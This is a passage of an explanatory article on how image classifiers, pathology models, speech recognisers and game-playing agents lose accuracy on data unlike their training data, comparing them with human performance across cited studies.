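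Hospital C has both kinds of scanner and assigns patients to them at random. The network still gives a higher pneumonia score to every image that looks like it came from A, even though the type of scanner is unrelated to pneumonia at C.

| Score based on | AUC at A and B, pooled | AUC at A or B alone | AUC at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or scanner only | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shadow only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
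| Both | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Using the hospital a scan came from as well as the shadow raises the pooled score from 0.70 to 0.83, but does not change the score within either hospital. A network that uses both would therefore score higher on an in-distribution test of pooled data than one that uses only the shadow, even though it would score 10 points lower at C, the new hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested this mechanism by building training sets of 10,000 Mount Sinai and 10,000 NIH patients. They held the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a rate of 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. With those two rates reversed, it scored 0.849 on the pooled test and 0.683 in Indiana.

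The rise in the pooled score is well established, but the fall in Indiana is less certain. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals scored highest of the three in Indiana, so pooling may still have been worthwhile, but it would have been a mistake to expect 0.931 at a new hospital.

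Programs extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' written reports, and the Mount Sinai program counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may therefore come from differences in how pneumonia was labeled, which reading the images better could not fix.

Training and testing in a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department without a mistake. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%. The researchers noticed the differences between the images only when they went back and looked.

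### COVID-19 and the letter beside the patient

In 2020, many teams announced networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Several teams took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks and tested them on images from other sources in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

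Their first dataset was built in the common way, by combining 112,120 negative images from NIH with 408 positive images that volunteers had gathered from websites and the figures of scientific papers. The second should have been better because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negatives from one hospital and 1,596 positives from several. The team trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about 47% and 60% of their advantage over chance.

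Performance dropped as much with simpler networks. The drop also remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so different labels are unlikely to explain it. Janizek told Physics World that changing the network's design had little effect, but changing the data had a large effect.

The team computed how much each pixel contributed to the networks' answers. The networks sometimes used the lungs, but they also used the left and right markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

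Such maps are suggestive at best, so the team also edited the images. They swapped the text markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, leaving the lungs untouched. For the negative X-ray, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive X-ray's score fell but stayed clearly positive, so the network did not rely on the marker alone. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects, so the network was using the markers as a shortcut.

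The evidence that cropping images to the lungs solves this problem is weak. *Mask of Truth* compares networks trained on whole medical images with networks trained on only the relevant organ, or on everything except that organ. On outside datasets, networks trained without the organ almost always scored close to 0.5 (chance), as they should. Networks trained on only the organ often did too, and for pneumonia, networks trained on whole images did best.

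A good external score can also be misleading. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the familiar and the new hospitals, a network that uses it as a shortcut can still do well on the external test. Zech and colleagues describe a worse case. A collapsed lung is often treated with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead. It would pass tests at hospitals everywhere but miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

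### Tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain to make the cells visible. Stains and scanners vary between laboratories, so each laboratory's slides have a recognisable tint. Camelyon17, a test set in the WILDS collection, measures how well networks classify slides despite these differences. The network must decide whether the centre of a small square of lymph node contains tumour.

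*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) lists 302,436 training squares from 30 slides at three hospitals, 33,560 in-distribution test squares from the same slides, and 85,054 out-of-distribution squares from ten slides at another hospital. Half the squares in each set contain tumour, so the rate of disease is the same in the training and test data, whereas it differed between Mount Sinai and Indiana. The main difference here is in how the tissue looks.

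This design probably makes the effect of changing hospitals look larger than it is. The network was trained on other squares from the same slides as the in-distribution test squares, while the out-of-distribution squares come from new slides as well as a new hospital. Ten slides from one hospital are also a small sample, however many squares they yield.

Most recent pathology systems start from a foundation model, a network trained on huge numbers of unlabelled slides. Developers reuse its encodings for many diagnoses. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten foundation models with 2,000 squares of tissue from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each square, they found the 50 others with the most similar encodings and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre.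 They then added up each count over all squares and divided the cancer-type total by the centre total to get a robustness index.

Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. For the other nine, similar encodings indicated the same centre more reliably than the same cancer. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's encodings identified the right centre 99.3% of the time and the right cancer type 83.0% of the time. When the squares with the encodings most similar to a test square's gave the wrong cancer type, the closest of them came from the same centre as the test square in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

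An encoding may contain information about which hospital a scan came from without the diagnosis depending on it, just as the vision encoders in the previous section contained a leg count that the rest of the system did not use. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tests whether the diagnosis does depend on it, by training whole-slide classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis are increasingly linked. Most combinations of encoding and classifier became much less accurate as the link grew stronger. On breast cancer slides, CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on images together with text, lost little accuracy.

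*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues tested 20 foundation models and found that those trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. The models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Standardising the slides' colours and then correcting the encodings for hospital effects still left a drop in performance between centres.

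Further training aimed directly at the problem has worked better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that every model tested gained between 0.048 and 0.366 on a robustness index, with scores levelling off near 0.9. The encodings still separated tissue types about as well as before. But the index measures a property of the encodings, so we can't tell from a gain of 0.3 how many more patients would receive the right diagnosis.

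### External tests in 2025 and 2026

For chest X-rays, the best recent measurement shows a much smaller gap than the early ones. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of network on 153,255 images from a Boston hospital. They tested these networks on images from NIH and Stanford and compared them with networks of the same kinds trained on each test site's own images. The score was AUC averaged over seven labels, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and a normal X-ray.

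At the higher of two image resolutions, the Boston networks scored 0.9 to 1.5 points below the local networks at NIH and 2.3 to 2.7 points below them at Stanford. The best Boston network scored 0.783 at NIH, compared with 0.793 for its local counterpart. At Stanford, the scores were 0.807 and 0.833. The 2018 study found gaps of 3.3 and 10.7 points in the same comparison, but it tested only pneumonia and its labels were less consistent.

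Broad pretraining does not seem to explain the smaller gap. Some of the networks started from DINOv3, a model trained without labels on an enormous collection of web images, and others from ordinary ImageNet training. DINOv3 raised scores both at the training hospital and elsewhere, but the scores of networks that started from ImageNet dropped about as little between hospitals. The size and variety of the Boston collection may matter more, but the study did not test this. All three sites are also large American institutions, and the Boston and Stanford labels came from the same program.

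A model's average performance across findings can hide poor performance on one of them. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a trial whose planners first tested their models on 1,092 outside X-rays. AUC was 0.96 for air around the lung but 0.81 for partly collapsed lung tissue, and the model found only 55% of the collapse cases at the chosen cut-off.

Results for other kinds of scan are similar. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found six studies from 2022 to 2025 that met its criteria. AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for a network that reads chest CT scans, and from 0.95 to 0.91 for a prostate cancer detector approved for sale in Europe. A detector of multiple sclerosis lesions scored 0.933 on outside scans when its training included artificial scans made by another network, and 0.836 when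 trained without them. Six studies are too few to show what is typical, and developers have less reason to publish a test that their product failed.

Small networks trained on one collection can still fail badly on another. *NeuroPlast* includes a skin cancer classifier trained on pictures from Vienna and tested on pictures from Barcelona without retraining. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it detected fell from an already low 45.2% to 18.6%.

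### What local data can recover

The comparison by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also gives a rough estimate of how much local data helps. At NIH, a network trained on 77,870 local images scored about one point higher than the unchanged Boston network. At Stanford, a network trained on 115,449 local images scored about two and a half points higher. Few hospitals have that many labelled images. However, these networks learned from local images instead of the Boston ones, and a network that learned from both might do better or need fewer local images.

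Much smaller collections can be enough for some tasks. *Sample‐Efficient Transfer Learning for Histopathological Detection of HNSCC* describes a foundation model fine-tuned on part of an outside collection of 1,224 images from 230 patients with and without head and neck cancer. The model reached an AUC of 0.9994 on the test images from that collection. This is an in-distribution result because the training and test images came from the same source. Without a score from before the fine-tuning, we can't tell how much the local images helped.

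Some failures may be fixable without retraining. AUC depends only on how a network ranks patients, so it can stay high at a new hospital even when the old cut-off flags far too many or too few of them. Zech and colleagues found that networks trained at NIH gave badly wrong probabilities at Mount Sinai, and vice versa. A hospital can correct this by choosing a new cut-off on its own labelled scans, without changing the network's weights, but a new cut-off can't fix a poor ranking.

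Retraining a network on one hospital's data can also teach it new shortcuts specific to that hospital, such as relying on differences between ward and emergency scanners. A better local score may therefore not last after the hospital replaces its scanners.

### Radiologists on the same images

Whether these drops count as brittleness depends on how well people read the same images, which the main studies here did not measure. Zech, DeGrave, Tayebi Arasteh and their colleagues compared networks with labels or with other networks. Radiologists wrote the reports behind many of those labels, but no second group of radiologists read the familiar and unfamiliar images under the same conditions.

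*Deep learning model for the automatic classification of COVID-19 pneumonia, non-COVID-19 pneumonia* compared a network with six radiologists, though not on X-rays from a hospital new to the network. They sorted 150 chest X-rays into COVID-19 pneumonia, other pneumonia and healthy. The radiologists classified 56.7% to 77.3% of them correctly, and the network 86.7%. The task is evidently hard for people, so a low score on COVID-19 images does not by itself show brittleness.

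The network's lead over radiologists is also hard to interpret. Some of its training images came from the same group of six hospitals as the test images, so it could have learned features of those hospitals that radiologists would ignore. Only testing both the network and radiologists at a hospital new to the network would show how much of the lead remains.

The marker experiment is strong evidence of brittleness even without that test, because a radiologist has no medical reason to change a diagnosis when someone moves a letter from one X-ray to another. The small losses in recent external tests are much weaker evidence, since radiologists might also lose a point or two on images from an unfamiliar hospital.

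## Transcribing speech outside the training recordings

Unlike with chest X-rays, researchers have several times tested people and machines on the same speech recordings. People once did far better. Lippmann and Carlson (1997) reported in *Speech recognition by humans and machines under conditions with severe channel variability* that listeners easily understood speech with all sound either above 3 kHz or below 1 kHz filtered out, while machines trained on unfiltered speech did much worse. The best recognisers of 2026 make fewer mistakes than listeners in many kinds of noise, but they still have trouble with fast speech, some impaired speech and overlapping voices.

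### Word error rate

To score a transcript, a program lines it up with the words the speaker said and finds the smallest number of changes that would make the two identical. The word error rate (WER) divides this number by the number of words spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words and N the number of words spoken.

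Suppose a bank customer says "please list my purchases over sixty pounds since last March", which is ten words. The transcript reads "please list purchases over sixteen pounds since the last March". The recogniser dropped "my", replaced "sixty" with "sixteen" and added "the", so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. All three errors count equally, although only the wrong amount would matter to the customer.

WER can exceed 100% because insertions are unlimited. If a child says "ball" and the transcript reads "thank you for watching", one substitution and three insertions give a WER of 400%. Some studies use the character error rate, which applies the same formula to letters.

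### History: the audiobook test

For years the standard test was LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of audiobook readings. In 2015, a recogniser called Deep Speech 2 had a word error rate (WER) of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, compared with 5.8% for people. Its developers suspected that general-purpose systems had little room left to improve on clean read speech. By 2021 the best WER on those recordings was 1.4%.

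Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, explain why these scores were misleading. The networks had trained on LibriSpeech, so their scores measured in-distribution performance. The human transcribers had not, so their score on the same audio measured how well they coped with unfamiliar recordings.

The same paper introduced Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of web audio with matching transcripts. The researchers compared it with a version of Meta's wav2vec 2.0, the LibriSpeech-trained network whose LibriSpeech score was closest to Whisper's. They tested Whisper zero-shot on every collection.

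| Test recordings | WER of wav2vec 2.0 | WER of Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Newspaper text read aloud (WSJ) | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Sentences read by volunteers (Common Voice) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Interviews in African American English (CORAAL) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Meetings recorded by one distant microphone (AMI) | 67.6% | 36.4% |
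| Average of all 13 sets except LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

The LibriSpeech score alone did not show this difference. As with CLIP and its web pictures, broad training data seems to be the main reason for Whisper's advantage, but the amount of data also mattered. When Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper on only 3,405 hours of their web audio, its average WER on a very similar group of English test sets was 30.5%, no better than that of wav2vec 2.0. The average fell to 14.4% with 13,621 hours and 10.9% with 54,486. Training on the full dataset, more than twelve times as much audio, lowered it by only one more percentage point.

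The team also compared the networks with a human transcriber. Networks trained on LibriSpeech matched or beat this person on LibriSpeech but made about twice as many errors as the person on other collections, while the best Whisper models did about as well as the person on all the collections. Because one person is a weak baseline, the team also compared Whisper with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. The four services that used only human transcribers were better than Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point. The fifth, which gave its transcribers computer assistance, was better by 1.15 points.

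### British accents and poor acoustics

A bank's voice assistant has to understand short requests in many accents, often over a bad connection. In October 2026, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, tested recognisers for this use at the British bank NatWest. Ninety people read realistic questions about spending and budgets in a quiet setting, producing 2,919 usable recordings. The researchers tested each recording as it was and with five kinds of simulated damage. WER, averaged over the recognisers and accents, was:

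- 6.0% on the clean recordings
- 9.8% with room echo
- 11.8% with added noise, music or babble
- 12.9% with telephone-quality sound
- 20.0% with competing voices
- 28.6% in the "environment" condition, which combined the effects of microphones and audio compression with a quieter voice

The next table shows the errors by accent, averaged over all six conditions. "Other British" includes Northern Irish, Welsh, Yorkshire, Manchester and Midlands accents.

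| Recogniser | Non-British | Other British | Scottish | Southern English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR, whole recording | 10.2% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR, one-second pieces | 12.8% | 13.3% | 22.2% | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| Cohere | 14.5% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| Whisper Turbo | 14.9% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 18.2% | 16.7% |
| Parakeet | 16.2% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 16.7% | 16.6% |
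| Parakeet, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 17.1% | 15.4% | 16.7% | 16.5% |
| Nemotron | 18.1% | 19.7% | 17.4% | 17.4% | 18.2% |
| Nemotron, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 16.7% | 15.2% | 15.8% | 16.1% |

Accent mattered much less than sound quality. The "other British" group had the highest WER in eight of the eleven set-ups, but usually by only one or two percentage points. Southern English speakers had no consistent advantage, and Whisper Turbo made more errors on their speech than on any other group's. Each group had only 20 to 26 speakers, so differences this small may come from individual voices. The test had no American group for comparison, but Haq and colleagues note that on an older collection of read speech, WER was 9.4% for American speakers and 15.2% to 16.6% for British ones.

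The one large accent gap, for Scottish speakers, came from how the recogniser received the audio. Qwen3-ASR had a WER of 11.4% on these speakers when it processed whole recordings, and 22.2% when it received them in one-second pieces to imitate live use. The network could therefore handle Scottish speech if it had enough of the sentence.

In the second half of the test, a language model converted each transcript into a database request. Recognisers with lower WER generally led to more correct requests, but a single transcription error could make a request wrong. Transcripts contained the correct name of one common retailer only 56.3% of the time. Some changed "60" days to "sixteen" or "six", so the assistant would confidently report spending for the wrong period.

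### Fast speech and whispering

People can follow speech that is somewhat faster than usual, and many choose to play recorded talks at higher speed. Speeding up speech can reduce the accuracy of current recognisers more than heavy noise does. For *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded three language researchers, one Australian, one Indian and one Chinese, discussing scientific papers. They tested three recognisers on the recordings at 1.5 times the original speed.

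| Recogniser | Australian, normal | Australian, faster | Indian, normal | Indian, faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1% | 25.6% | 4.1% | 17.1% |
| Phi-4 | 8.6% | 20.8% | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| Whisper | 18.2% | 26.0% | 9.6% | 14.8% |

Strong white noise raised the three recognisers' WER on the Australian speaker less, to 10.9%, 14.1% and 22.5%. CrisperWhisper's low error at normal speed is probably an underestimate, because people made the reference transcripts by correcting its output. The study used only one speaker per accent, so it can't separate the effect of an accent from that of a voice.

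Jin and colleagues did not test listeners on the faster recordings, so we don't know how much human performance drops on them. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) compared listeners with Whisper at varying speaking rates and found that Whisper's errors did not follow the same pattern as human intelligibility.

Whispering is another change that leaves the words intact. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), all the dictation systems tested had word error rates between 0.8% and 2.5% on normal speech. Four left out 26% to 32% of whispered words, while the others left out at most 3%. For one of the four, a version of Qwen, the main cause was a separate program that detects whether anyone is speaking. Making this program less strict reduced the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%. A product can therefore fail on whispered speech even when its recogniser's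 learned representation handles it well.

### What fine-tuning repaired

Haq and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron and Parakeet on British-accented financial requests recorded under telephone-like conditions. Nemotron's word error rate fell from 18.2% to 16.1%, and the gap between its best and worst accent groups narrowed from 2.3 to 1.5 points. Fine-tuning helped most on telephone-quality audio, which matched the new training data. Parakeet's average error rate hardly changed. It fell by 1.1 points for the "other British" group but rose by 0.4 points for non-British speakers.

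Haq and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning closed much of the robustness gap for Nemotron. That is generous if judged by average word error rate, because fine-tuning closed 2.1 points of the 7.1-point gap between Nemotron and Qwen3-ASR, which the team had not fine-tuned.

Training on many accents can make a recogniser worse for a particular use. Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned Whisper on a large collection of English in many accents, and the medium-sized model's WER on their research discussions rose from 13.5% to 15.8%. They then fine-tuned it on the discussions themselves, and WER fell to 4.5%. The training and test recordings had the same speakers and similar subjects, so the 4.5% is an in-distribution score. The model may have improved as much by learning the technical vocabulary and the speakers' voices as by learning their accents.

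Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, found a similar trade-off in networks that recognise single spoken commands. Among networks trained on clean speech, the lowest error rate in vehicle noise and gunshots was 13.2%. Adding such noise to the training recordings cut this to 4.8%, but the lowest error rate on clean commands from speakers in another collection rose from 2.8% to 5.4%. Networks that started from the encodings of HuBERT, a model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled speech, avoided most of this trade-off. After noise training, the best of them had error rates of 5.3% in noise and 2.0% on the other collection.

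### Children's and impaired speech

Speech recognisers make the most errors on speakers whose voices are rare in training data. Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to Robots*, tested four recognisers on eight public speech collections. WER ranged from 2.9% to 6.1% on an archive of people with many different accents reading the same paragraph. It rose to between 26% and 32% for speakers with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that weakens the muscles used in speaking. For children with a cleft lip and palate, WER was 170% for the best recogniser and 668% for the worst.

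These last figures reflect invented text as well as misrecognised words. Many of the children's recordings contain only one short word or syllable, and the recognisers sometimes produced long passages that were not in the audio. Some misidentified the language as Arabic or Korean and produced random characters.

Pekarek Rosin and colleagues had no human baseline, and other studies show why one is needed for impaired speech. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) concerns one Czech speaker with severely impaired speech. Eight strangers transcribed the speaker's recordings with an average character error rate of 118%, so they understood essentially nothing. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%. The best assistant, at 42%, was clearly more accurate than a recogniser trained for this speaker, but also had strong prior knowledge of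 what the speaker was likely to say.

A speech recogniser that fails on one man's impaired speech is no more brittle than a stranger who can't understand him, and both can improve with exposure. According to *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), fine-tuning Whisper's large model on a few hours of such a man's speech reduced its word error rate from 30% to 12%, and the model could handle sentences that were not in its training recordings. The man uses it in a phone app that repeats his words in a clear synthetic voice. Background noise and competing voices still reduce its accuracy in cafés and on the street.

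Results are mixed for speakers with milder impairments. In a pilot study of three patients, *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation*, the recogniser did better than most untrained listeners on one patient. It did worse than all of them on another patient's sentences, even though the listeners were not native English speakers.

### Listeners and machines in noise

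Researchers describe the level of noise relative to speech by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), measured in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the speech and the noise have equal power. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth.

When Radford and colleagues added pub noise to LibriSpeech, many networks trained on that collection beat Whisper when the noise was faint, but all of them did worse once the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) fell below 10 dB. That experiment did not test human listeners, but *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) made a direct comparison with 20 people. The recordings lasted about 11 seconds and had an SNR between −2.5 and 10 dB. Participants could pause and replay them, which removed the disadvantage of hearing a sentence only once. They also heard versions that enhancement programs had processed to remove the noise.

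The table gives word accuracy, which is 100% minus WER. The last two columns are for the enhancement programs that left the speech easiest and hardest for people to understand.

| | Clean | Noisy | Best enhancement | Worst enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |
| Whisper Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| Whisper Base | 97.4% | 85.4% | 83.0% | 64.4% |
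| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |

Noise lowered people's accuracy by 9.5 points, Parakeet's by 2.0 and Whisper Turbo's by 4.0, so on this test the strongest recognisers were not brittle in the sense used here. The older wav2vec 2.0 was brittle, since it was slightly more accurate than people without noise but lost 25.9 points with it. Speech enhancement improved wav2vec 2.0's accuracy but reduced that of people and the newer recognisers. De Oliveira and colleagues think the newer recognisers had been trained on plenty of noisy speech but not on the distortions that enhancement introduces.

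They also report that Parakeet and Whisper beat people in every condition, but in their own results the small Whisper Base did worse than listeners in ordinary noise and with some enhancement programs. The scoring also slightly favors the machines, since a transcript with more errors than spoken words counted as 0% accurate, no matter how many made-up words it contained.

*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British listeners with several versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, in pub noise and in static with the same frequency range as speech. Some speakers wore a cotton face mask. According to the University of Zurich's account of the study, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Whisper large-v3 beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where they tied. The sentences gave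 few clues to the next word, so guessing from context is unlikely to explain the whole result. This version of Whisper was trained on more than 500 years of audio.

*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) compared Whisper with 40 listeners on Arabic sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. At −10 dB, Whisper's word error rate (WER) was 25% on commands and 20% on questions. The rates were 32% and 18% for sighted listeners with normal hearing, 11% and 4% for blind listeners, and 49% and 26% for hearing-impaired listeners without their hearing aids. The paper's overall figures are much higher, and for most groups they equal the sum of the two rates, which suggests an arithmetic mistake. The groups of listeners still differed far more from each other than Whisper did from the sighted group.

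People still transcribe some material better than speech recognisers do. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) used degraded recordings of New Jersey licence plate numbers, and paid online workers generally did better than Google's recogniser and two versions of Whisper. Plate numbers have no grammar or likely next word to help either listeners or recognisers, so the result suggests that recognisers depend more on that help.

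### Invented text

People and models with similar error rates can make very different mistakes. In Patman and Chodroff's experiment, people who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment. wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions. Whisper tended to write complete, grammatical sentences with some wrong content. In Aldholmi's study, sighted listeners likewise left out many more words than they added, while Whisper added more than it left out.

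The designs of the two networks help explain this. wav2vec 2.0 selects the text for each slice of sound independently of the text it selects for the others, so unclear sounds can produce impossible words. Whisper encodes up to 30 seconds of audio, then generates the transcript piece by piece, based on both the encoded audio and the text so far. When the sound is unclear, the text so far can still make some continuation likely. The same process can get stuck in a loop. In tests by de Oliveira and colleagues, one Whisper transcript repeated itself so many times that its WER exceeded 2,000%.

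Some invented text comes from conventions in the training transcripts. Early versions of Whisper often added a speaker's name, usually the wrong one. Many web transcripts name the speaker, although the audio rarely reveals who it is, so training rewarded guessing. Radford and colleagues removed this behaviour by briefly fine-tuning Whisper on transcripts without speaker names.

Parakeet, which processes audio in order as it transcribes, invented less text than the other recognisers Pekarek Rosin and colleagues tested. An invented sentence can be worse for a reader than a gap, because it gives no sign that anything is missing.

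### Several people talking at once

Competing speech is harder for recognisers than most other noise. In the bank's test, it raised WER to 20.0%, compared with 11.8% for the noise condition. *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026) measured errors in two-person conversations recorded by smart glasses, using a character error rate that also penalises crediting words to the wrong speaker. The mean error rate was 8.6% in sessions where people talked over each other at most 5% of the time, and 14.2% where they did so more than 15% of the time. *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (2025) describes recognition of natural group conversation as still limited.

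Invented text is again a problem in extreme cases. *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (2024) tested Whisper on speech mixed with the babble of eight other voices at −10 dB, and Whisper made about three errors for every character spoken. A network that also learned to identify voices made about one error per character, which is no better than producing no text.

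These studies did not test people on the same recordings. People can follow one conversation in a crowded room, but it is uncertain how much better they are at this than current speech recognisers. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox*, tried to measure the gap with an "auditory Turing test" of overlapping voices, heavy noise and distorted speech. Nine volunteers averaged 52%, and the best model, GPT-4o's audio version, scored 6.9%.

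That contrast is questionable for several reasons. The paper calls human performance "near-perfect" in one passage, although the volunteers' scores ranged from 30% to 83%. They answered only 23 challenges, compared with 131 for each model. The reported total of 917 tests is those 131 clips multiplied by seven models, which included some of the smallest versions of Whisper. The paper also lists 262 tests "with errors", exactly twice 131, and two models got nothing right, so those two may not have worked at all.

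Instructions also complicate any such comparison. Researchers can tell a listener to follow the woman's voice and ignore the man's, but an ordinary recogniser has no setting for this and may reasonably transcribe both. Noever and McKee found that telling the recogniser that two people were speaking made little difference. Using another program to separate the voices first significantly improved its accuracy on overlapping speech.

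## Playing altered versions of a familiar video game

In a video game, each move changes what appears on the screen next, so one bad choice can lead a system into situations that never arose in training. Most research on this problem uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. By 2020, the best agents (the systems that choose the moves) had beaten the human reference scores on all the standard Atari games. But many agents still lose nearly all their points when someone changes a colour or makes the game easier.

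### Learning from frames and score

Researchers usually train a separate agent for each game, starting from random weights and giving it only the picture and the score. Software shrinks each frame to an 84 × 84 grid of brightness values and stacks the latest four, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The game runs at 60 frames a second and repeats each chosen move for four frames, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second.

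One standard method, deep Q-learning, trains the network to output a number Q(s, a) for each possible move. This estimates the total future reward from making move a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. After each move, training compares the estimate with a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the number of points just scored, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the moves a′ available there. The discount γ, often 0.99, makes later points count slightly less. Suppose the network's value for moving up in Pong is 0.50, nobody scores, and the best move in the next situation has a value of 0.70. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.693, so training changes the weights to raise the value of moving up a little. Over millions of repetitions, the value of a point spreads back to the moves that led to it. An agent trained this way is usually called a DQN,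 for deep Q-network.

Another widely used method, PPO, trains two outputs. The "actor" gives a probability for each move, and the "critic" predicts future reward. When a move leads to more reward than the critic predicted, training makes that move more likely.

If the ball and some other object are equally good guides to the right move, neither method favours the ball.

### The human-normalized score

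A good score in Pong is 20 and a good score in Kangaroo is several thousand, so researchers convert both to a common scale. The human-normalized score is

(A − R) / (H − R)

where A is the agent's average score, R the score from random moves and H the score of a human reference player. Random play gives 0% and the human reference 100%.

The score in Pong is the player's points minus the opponent's, and ranges from −21 to 21. Random play averages −20.7, and the professional game tester usually used as the human reference averages 14.6. A PPO agent that averages 18 therefore has a human-normalized score of (18 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 38.7 / 35.3, or 110%.

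The result depends heavily on which human the agent is compared with. Ordinary volunteers with a few minutes' practice averaged −15.2 in Pong, which is only 16% on this scale. The agent's 110% is also an in-distribution result, measured on the same game it trained on.

### History: Frostbite and Breakout

In Frostbite, the player hops between ice floes to gather blocks for an igloo. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) compared DQN with professional players of the game. DQN trained on about 924 hours of play and the professionals practised for about two, yet DQN reached less than 10% of the human level. Lake and colleagues argued that people build a model of how a game works, including its objects, causes and goals, whereas methods like deep Q-learning find features that correlate with reward.

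Later agents matched human scores. A DQN agent tested in 2025 averaged 5,431 points on Frostbite, above the professional reference score of 4,335. This result didn't show whether a high-scoring agent could still play well if the game changed.

An early test used Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. *Schema Networks* (2017) trained an agent on the ordinary game with a method called A3C, then raised the paddle by a few pixels, which was enough to disrupt the agent's play. A rival system that learned explicit rules about how objects affect one another did better on every altered version. But the A3C agent had trained on only 200,000 frames, less than an hour of play, so inexperience may account for some of its failure.

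### Making the game easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested both fully trained agents and people. Their software, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, most of which are meant to make the game easier.

A lower score on a harder version of a game could reflect the added difficulty. That explanation is much less likely when the alteration makes the enemies stand still or changes a colour.

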